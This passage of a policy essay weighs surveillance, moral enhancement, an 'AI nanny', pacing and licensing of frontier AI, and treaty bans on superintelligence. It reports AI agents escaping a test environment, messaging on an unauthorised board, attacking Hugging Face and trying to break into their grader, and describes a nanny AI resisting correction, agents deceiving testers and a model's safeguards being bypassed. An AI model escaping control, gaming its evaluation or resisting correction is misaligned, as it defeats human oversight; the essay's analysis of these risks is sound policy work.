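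Persson and Savulescu also deny that people have a moral right to privacy. Hauskeller (2012), commenting on their book, noted that such a right would stand in the way of more extensive state surveillance, and found it hard to accept that individual liberty must shrink. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu explain that they deny only a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. The methods used to get the information, or what people do with it, could still violate other rights, and the law may protect privacy for the common good. One of their arguments is that an all-knowing God would violate everybody's privacy and yet could be morally perfect. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies that the possibility of such a God is compatible with a right to privacy. Even if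 there is no such right, a state that forced people to wear cameras might still wrong them by using force.

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the larger project of moral enhancement threatens freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans able to stand "though free to fall". Harris argues that doing good is no virtue in someone who could not have done otherwise. He would not wish to give up freedom for survival, and considers freedom as precious as life, perhaps more so.

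In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement need not reduce freedom on either of two views. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, enhancement need not make them less free, since it only makes them act more often on what they already believe is right. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, enhancement cannot fully determine them either. This is a good defence of their view of freedom, but it damages their case about safety, because in the second case some people would still choose to do evil, and Persson and Savulescu originally worried that even a few such people could be too many.

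Persson and Savulescu then imagined a "God Machine" that would prevent every murder, torture or rape by reading everyone's mind and changing a decision just before it leads to one. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend the machine as a thought experiment, not a plan. It would leave people free to commit theft or tax fraud, and an elected assembly could review most of its rules. They compare people who never consider murder to someone who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked, and they argue that such a person stays freely.

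Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that a person whose government has secretly cancelled her passport has lost something even if she never tries to travel. Pettit's idea of non-domination supports him, since she now depends on an official's goodwill without knowing it. Harris also doubts that anyone could trust the machine to stay within its limits. He is less fair in saying that Persson and Savulescu endorse the machine, because the sentence he quotes is about biomedical enhancement.

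Harris has the better argument about whether secret control reduces freedom. But it doesn't follow that the freedom to commit mass murder is worth the risk, because the victims bear most of it. Harris may choose to risk his own life for liberty, but an attacker with an engineered virus would endanger people who have made no such choice.

His argument that Persson and Savulescu have changed their position is harder to answer. In 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction. By 2016 they were mostly defending enhancement that strengthens moral motives. Better motives might help a lot with climate change, where the behaviour of the majority matters, but Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that moral enhancement would do very little to stop a lone attacker unless it reached almost everyone.

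### An artificial nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would have a machine watch the world. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and within 200 years it would have to hand control over to a more intelligent AI. His *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity permanently.

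Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he presents the nanny as an unpleasant necessity, like government. He argues that nobody can stop technology, that it lets people do more damage with less skill and money, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. He also assumes that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a singularity, and that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

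The most doubtful assumption is that a nanny would be easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, an entry on the forum GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building any friendly superintelligence. Goertzel can reply that keeping an AI's goals fixed is easier if it doesn't rebuild itself. But he expected engineers to write the goals explicitly into the system, and admitted that the job might be harder if they didn't understand well how it worked. Today's leading models are large neural networks that learn from data, so they are closer to the harder case.

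He thinks a halt would fail because China and Russia would treat American restraint as an opportunity. Yet he concedes that a nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone or the most powerful governments to cooperate more than they do now. Governments able to agree on a machine with power over all of them might also be able to agree on a halt. If one party imposed a nanny with the wrong goals, the result could be a lasting tyranny, even if the nanny stepped down after 200 years as planned. The nanny might also block attempts to correct it, because its goals would include suppressing technologies that threatened its work.

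### Testing the premises

An obvious objection to all three arguments is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million does, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Many of them would lack the necessary skill or persistence, and a group with political demands might negotiate. If only one in a thousand succeeded, there would still be about eight attacks. Civilisation would probably survive the destruction of eight cities, horrifying as that would be, but it might not survive eight releases of a pathogen that could each kill billions. The objection is therefore strong against weapons that destroy one city at a time, but weak against a weapon that could kill billions in a single use.

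In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković adds that oppression can create the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common such people are. If halving the number of would-be destroyers removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, doubling that number should add only about as much. Repression would have to multiply their numbers many times to cancel the benefit of a system that reliably caught them.

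Defence may also keep pace with attack. Persson and Savulescu say that harming is much easier than helping, and cite a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes. Harris replies that a passenger overpowered a bomber in 2009 on a flight carrying 290 people, and that a vaccine eradicated smallpox. But defences can spread slowly. The first smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, yet the disease killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. An attacker may need to succeed only once in one place, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. Some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, may never have an adequate defence. Still, nobody has shown that this is true of biology or AI, and better defences would reduce the need to watch people.

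A more serious objection is that world government could itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom replies, in part, that it would need only enough power to prevent wars between great powers and control the worst technologies. He also points out that the threat of nuclear war remains after decades of obvious danger and only limited disarmament, so waiting for governments to cooperate once a new threat appears is also a gamble. But he doesn't require the world government to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to be able to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a power could be very hard to remove. His definition of devastation also makes the comparison uneven, because it includes the loss of 15 per cent of the population, from which civilisation might recover, while a permanent tyranny is by definition irreversible.

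Ćirković would rather have researchers map which technologies lead to which others before developing them, mark the dangerous branches and perhaps leave them alone. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows how the main groups of parts work together. To the objection that technology is too complex to map, Ćirković replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, and that sceptics should have to prove their case. That is an odd place to put the burden of proof, since people would be relying on the map for their survival. The comparison with a mechanic is also weak, because a mechanic has learned from thousands of similar cars, while researchers have no future technologies to examine.

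Even so, a partial map would be useful and would restrict liberty only slightly. Bostrom already recommends some targeted measures for biology, such as background checks in certain laboratories and a few closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA. But a detailed guide to the most destructive inventions would also help anyone who wanted to use them. And someone would still have to stop people from pursuing forbidden lines of research, so mapping could reduce policing but probably not replace it.

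### How much depends on the odds

If someone will eventually invent an easy way to cause mass destruction, and no defence or narrower control can stop it, Bostrom's conclusion is hard to reject. A society that kept all its present liberties would probably lose them anyway, along with a large part of its population. But surveillance would still have to work, and it could still do more harm than the invention it was meant to guard against.

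A rough calculation shows how much the case depends on the odds. Let v be the chance that such an invention arrives this century, s the share of the danger that worldwide monitoring would remove, and t the chance that the monitoring would lead to lasting tyranny. If D is how bad the devastation would be and T how bad the tyranny would be, monitoring is worthwhile only if

v × s × D > t × T.

This leaves out the everyday loss of privacy and the everyday benefit of less crime. Suppose monitoring would remove 80 per cent of the danger and had a 5 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. If the two disasters were equally bad, v would have to exceed 6.25 per cent. If the tyranny were ten times as bad, because people could recover from the devastation but not from the tyranny, v would have to exceed 62.5 per cent. If the disasters were equally bad but monitoring carried a 5 per cent chance of tyranny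 each decade, the total chance would reach 40 per cent over the century, and v would have to exceed 50 per cent.

These numbers are invented. Someone who thinks v is 5 per cent should reject worldwide monitoring in all three cases, and someone who thinks it is 70 per cent should accept it in all three. Neither could show the other to be wrong, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate v.

Whether the argument for watching everyone applies to AI depends largely on how many people could build a dangerous system. As long as building one takes an enormous data centre, the danger comes mainly from a few companies and governments, and controls can focus on them. If one person could do it with an ordinary computer, the argument would apply to AI as directly as it would to the bombs made of glass and batteries.

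## Licences, evaluators and speed limits

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so a government could slow AI considerably without watching anyone else. Many proposals would let development continue under conditions, such as requiring a company to get approval before training or releasing a model, admit outside evaluators, or wait before using a new model to build the next one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

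### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of the few that such rules would cover. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of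 hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are far more informative. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. The delay would also give the public time to decide how to use the technology.

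Slowing AI development could also delay medical progress, since Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay would be worthwhile even for people now alive if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each leading company admits outside evaluators and gives them roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
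- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. The Japanese report Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

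- Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, under clear procedures.
- Independent evaluators get employee-like access.
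- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and officials can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

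Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this voluntarily. It is delaying its next main training run from November to January, moving well over a hundred technical staff into safety and related work, and trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another during testing. Amodei called the training delay a precaution, not a response to any incident.

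These steps probably cost Anthropic money, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was restraint. The company had released its most capable public model three weeks before the essay. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes a sceptic who thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and called the result moral restraint. The difficulty of telling a voluntary delay from an ordinary one is a good argument for letting someone inside the company to check.

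### What each measure would require

The measures differ in what companies would have to reveal and what the law would forbid.

| Measure | Who must comply | What they must reveal | What becomes unlawful | Freedom affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved safety case | Developers of models above a threshold | Test results, safeguards, training plans | Training or releasing a model without approval | Developers face more interference, and users may get products later |
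| Embedded evaluators | The same companies and their staff | Internal records, training runs, incidents | Refusing access or hiding records | Companies lose privacy, while the public gains a check on their power |
| Waiting period | Companies that use AI to build AI | What each new model does inside the company | Using the model on its successor too early | Researchers may not run certain experiments |
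| Agreed limit on progress | Companies that sign, or all of them if a law requires it | Compute, training methods, capability scores | Exceeding the limit | Companies compete less, so customers have fewer options |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, so it bears the burden of proof, as risk-averse governance would require. An AI company can test a finished model before release, but before training it can only predict what the model will do, so officials reviewing a safety case at that stage would mostly be judging the company's precautions. Requiring approval only at release would leave a large gap, because it wouldn't cover models used inside companies. About 95 per cent of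 the agents in the July incident ran on an internal OpenAI model.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps a separate one that it treats as the real one. An approval system therefore needs officials who can recognise a bad argument, but most people with that skill work for the companies.

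Embedded evaluators might help, but their independence is doubtful. Amodei models them on the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervision depends on government power and the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people who might earn five times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas these evaluators would have a contract with the company they examine, which keeps a narrow power to redact their findings. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying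 the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

Karpf's broader objection is that the head of an AI company should not set the industry's pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei's proposals also suit Anthropic, and the company could revise its promises when they became inconvenient. This objection is strong against voluntary promises but weaker against the November plan, which would give officials legal power to block Anthropic's own models. Lawmakers could also take Amodei's evidence seriously and still write the rules without him. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes admitting evaluators, which burdens Anthropic and is therefore credible, from the other two steps, which would bind its competitors as well.

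The waiting period is the closest thing in the plan to a speed limit. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helps to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, though, and a company could try to divide a large improvement into steps too small to trigger it. Enforcement would require knowing which models the company's researchers were using and for what.

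Four 90-day waits add up to roughly the extra year that Amodei wants, if no other useful work on capabilities happens during them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the year for safety research could use up the whole lead. In practice a wait would use up less of it, because researchers could go on using older models. Amodei also wants tighter chip export controls, to slow China. Anyone who thinks those controls will fail has a serious reason to oppose a limit that binds only American companies.

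An agreement among companies to limit progress might currently be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and courts treat the clearest cases as unlawful without weighing any benefits. Holland & Knight warn that a joint promise to slow capability development could fall into this category, even if the motive is safety. The companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research and set their own timetables. In one version of Amodei's second step, a model that reached a capability checkpoint, such as breaking into software by itself at a certain success rate, would need particular safety certificates before development continued. He suggests that governments mediate or waive the antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

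Their suspicion is reasonable, since a safety pact, like a cartel, would give customers worse products than competition would. A legal limit would avoid private bargaining among rivals, but the largest companies might still influence the law. Limits agreed between countries are harder still, because nobody can observe a rate of self-improvement by satellite the way they can count missiles.

### Responses from OpenAI, Washington and Beijing

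Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported Amodei within hours. He says in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* that "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress will stay rapid, though slower than it could be because safety cases and monitoring are expensive. Altman describes a narrow path between losing control to AI and letting one company, person or country gain too much power. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Each company could slow down alone, but antitrust law may forbid an agreement between them.

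Trump rejected the proposal two days after it appeared, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He soon called fears about AI a hoax and wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). According to the same report, China's Foreign Ministry called for cooperation over confrontation and rejected attempts to curb Chinese technology. *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes experts who consider the whole debate a disguised effort to contain China. Amodei gave them some grounds for this view by asking Beijing for a joint speed limit while defending controls meant to keep China behind.

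On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. For now the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord sets no waiting period or limit on progress. Some in Congress consider even Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

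### How the United States restricted two models in 2026

The government had already used some of the power Trump described. On 2 June he signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed security agencies to build a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. Companies would then voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence.

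Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

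Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms privately, so other companies could not use them to learn what they had to do.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The request is difficult to classify on Berlin's account, which defines liberty as the absence of interference, because no public order compelled OpenAI to hold back. On Pettit's account it is a clear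 case of domination, because OpenAI had just seen what officials could do to a company that displeased them.

The legal basis for the June order was also weak. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that a model's outputs don't exist until somebody asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access doesn't count as release. The department could have put the models on its control list instead, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule creating the category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Just Security, courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. A voluntary framework backed by an unspoken threat largely avoids court review, since a company that complies has nothing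 to appeal.

There is a case for the government's action. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. If the flaw had been as dangerous as they feared, months of consultation would have made no sense. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is severely critical of Trump, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting, so outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests, a wish to crush a company the administration disliked.

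The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which gives a hypothetical example of how officials could abuse the secrecy. They could let the Republican Party use a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats, without anyone else finding out.

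### Published rules and official discretion

Aviation has a stricter but less arbitrary system. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes its safety standards for aircraft and normally takes public comments before changing them. A manufacturer that shows its design meets the standards is entitled to a certificate. The agency can suspend or revoke a certificate, but the holder can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a court. Aircraft manufacturers have much less negative liberty than AI companies, since they can't sell an airliner without permission, but they are less exposed to an official's personal dislike.

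Published rules don't prevent fast action. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max had killed 346 people, the agency grounded the aircraft by emergency order. It published the order and, twenty months later, the changes required before the aircraft could fly again. The case also shows the limits of the model, because the agency had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and had missed the danger of the flawed flight-control software. Appeals that protect a company from its regulator don't help passengers when the regulator trusts the company too much.

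AI also lacks aviation's accepted methods for showing that a system is safe enough. Regulators can require that catastrophic failures of an airliner be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, but no one can calculate such a figure for an AI agent that might deceive its testers. Detailed rules could soon be out of date, so some regulatory discretion is probably unavoidable. Amodei's plan provides it by letting an agency extend the waiting period.

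Giving officials discretion is less dangerous if their decisions expire. Congress could let them stop a model immediately but make the stop lapse unless they gave a court their reasons within a few weeks. American free speech law already has a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech but would build similar protections into any licence for them. The judges would need access to secret evidence and their own technical advice, or they might defer to the officials.

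Some risk-tolerant writers would rather not create the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies can share new models with government testers a few weeks early without any new law. It also warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. The events of June support that warning, but they also show that the power can exist without a licensing law. Officials used export controls instead, with fewer safeguards than a statute could have provided.

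### Who carries the burden

As written, nearly all of these duties fall on a few rich companies. Their staff would lose some privacy to the evaluators and some freedom to choose experiments. Ordinary people could still use AI without registering or submitting to inspection, so the rules would be far less intrusive than requiring everyone to wear a camera.

Users would still be affected. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, all its users lost access for nineteen days, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. If the company had been able to block only the people the order covered, it would have had to ask customers to prove their nationality, and so collect personal information from people who had done nothing wrong. Foreign researchers would have lost access either way. Restricting a model to approved organisations also favours established institutions over students and independent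 security researchers, who may be just as able to find a dangerous flaw.

Smaller developers worry instead about the cost of complying. The American Conservative argues that only established companies could afford heavy costs, which would protect them from newcomers and perhaps from open models, whose weights anyone can download. A licence that covered only the most capable models would spare most newcomers at first. It would be hard to apply to open models, though, because their developers cannot recall copies or supervise what users do with them. Academics who study how models work would lose a lot if companies stopped releasing weights.

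The number of people under such rules would also depend on how lawmakers defined the threshold. If they fixed it at a certain level of capability, a law written for five or six large companies would gradually cover universities and small companies too, as training became cheaper. If they raised it as the best models improved, the law would still cover only the largest companies, but it would eventually exempt models with the abilities that had justified it.

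## What a worldwide halt would have to control

Licences and waiting periods bind companies within one government's reach, but a halt in one country would not hold back AI for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, a third developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. People who want a long halt therefore want it worldwide, which means controlling many more people than licences would.

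### Three plans for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They would ban anyone from keeping more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research into more powerful or efficient AI techniques, and accept military strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort.

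Scher and colleagues at the same institute have drafted a similar ban as a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft would put the United States and China in charge, as the first two members of an executive council. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities before training.

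| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

The proposed treaty's upper limit on training is about a third of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, so they would not lose the chatbots of that time. Officials could also exempt projects they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

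The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would forbid only systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. He hopes that "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, could still provide most of the benefits. He suggests in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) capping training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, and capping how fast a finished system may run. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

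Aguirre's plan would leave scientists much freer than the MIRI treaty would, but autonomy is harder for inspectors to judge than operations are to count. Carlsmith also suspects that people would lose more by giving up autonomous systems than Aguirre hopes. The escape of 1,200 agents at OpenAI in July suggests that companies already find autonomy too useful to leave out.

Aguirre thinks the alternative is worse. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his plan Keep The Future Human, describes four ways the race could end. Somebody could stop it, one side could win and stop the others, the racers could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He expects every ending except the first to lead to a catastrophic war or to humans losing control to AI. This assumes that a country about to lose would notice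 in time and rather fight than accept defeat, which is plausible but far from certain.

### From chip factories to small clusters

Chip factories are the easiest place to start enforcing a halt because there are so few. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre that installs it. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap how many the world makes each year.

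At this stage the treaty mainly restricts a few large companies and the countries that refuse to join. Members could not sell AI chips to those countries and would need permission to sell them other fairly modern chips. People there might have trouble buying phones and cars because their government refused to join.

A halt would also have to control data centres. Intelligence agencies could easily find those with 100,000 top AI chips from their size and electricity use, and could probably find those with 10,000. Owners would keep their buildings and chips but would have to accept continuous inspection, with cameras, power meters and staff on site. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely, which would let the United States and China, acting together, shut down other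 countries' AI.

Smaller clusters are harder to find and belong to more people. The MIRI draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies but hardly any hobbyists. Owners would have 120 days to register their chips, and some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them over the internet. Governments would look for unregistered chips using sales records, interviews with technicians and, where they suspected concealment, the police.

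Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because that many would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. They admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. A lower limit, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's eight, would be safer if governments could enforce it, but they would have to search more premises, including smaller ones.

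### Research, publication and individual researchers

A halt would have to control research as well as chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The MIRI treaty would therefore restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and training methods that would work outside monitored buildings. The treaty would ban funding, teaching or publishing research that officials classed as prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

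A technical body under the council would decide where the boundary lies. In an emergency, its head could move the boundary immediately and keep it there for up to 30 days without the council's approval, so a lecture that was legal one week might be a crime the next. Scientists could ask the body to clarify or change a rule, but only governments could use the treaty's dispute procedure.

In the United States such a ban would also raise a constitutional question that courts have never settled. Scientific papers are clearly speech, though it is debatable whether model weights are. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case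 before the Supreme Court ruled.

Enforcing the research ban would mean monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects resemble forbidden ones. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct, but its presence would probably discourage researchers from revealing a secret state project. To help offset this, the treaty includes anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

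National law would set the penalties, which would have to be severe enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act, and suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### Enforcement against governments

A government that broke the treaty could face extra monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware or economic sanctions. If these failed or would take too long, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. The council would review the attack afterwards. These measures could also target countries that had never signed, on the grounds that a superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli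 and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025.

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a nuclear war. The threat would therefore be least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The draft also weakens inspections by requiring the whole council to agree before a suspected secret site is inspected. Each of the two founding members could veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies.

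Other countries would have less protection. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and a member that withdrew would lose access to AI chips and might still face attack. On Pettit's account of freedom, smaller countries would be less free because they could not check this power, even if Washington and Beijing used it well.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the system, but they think unrestrained development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is in tension with their belief that nobody is on course to control one. If that belief is right, the race will most likely end in extinction, so the danger of a dictator with an obedient superintelligence arises mainly if they are mistaken.

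### Why the burden grows with time

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Carlsmith uses this figure to ask how soon a secret project could catch up with a leader who had stopped. If the project has a share s of the leader's compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, it catches up after

log(1/s) ÷ log(g) years.

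With a halving every eight months, g is about 2.8. A project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would catch up in about 27 months, and one with 1 per cent in about 53.

Epoch AI's more recent *the least understood driver of ai progress* estimates a much faster fall, of about tenfold a year, which would shorten the two periods to 12 and 24 months. This is a rough guess, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a still higher figure.

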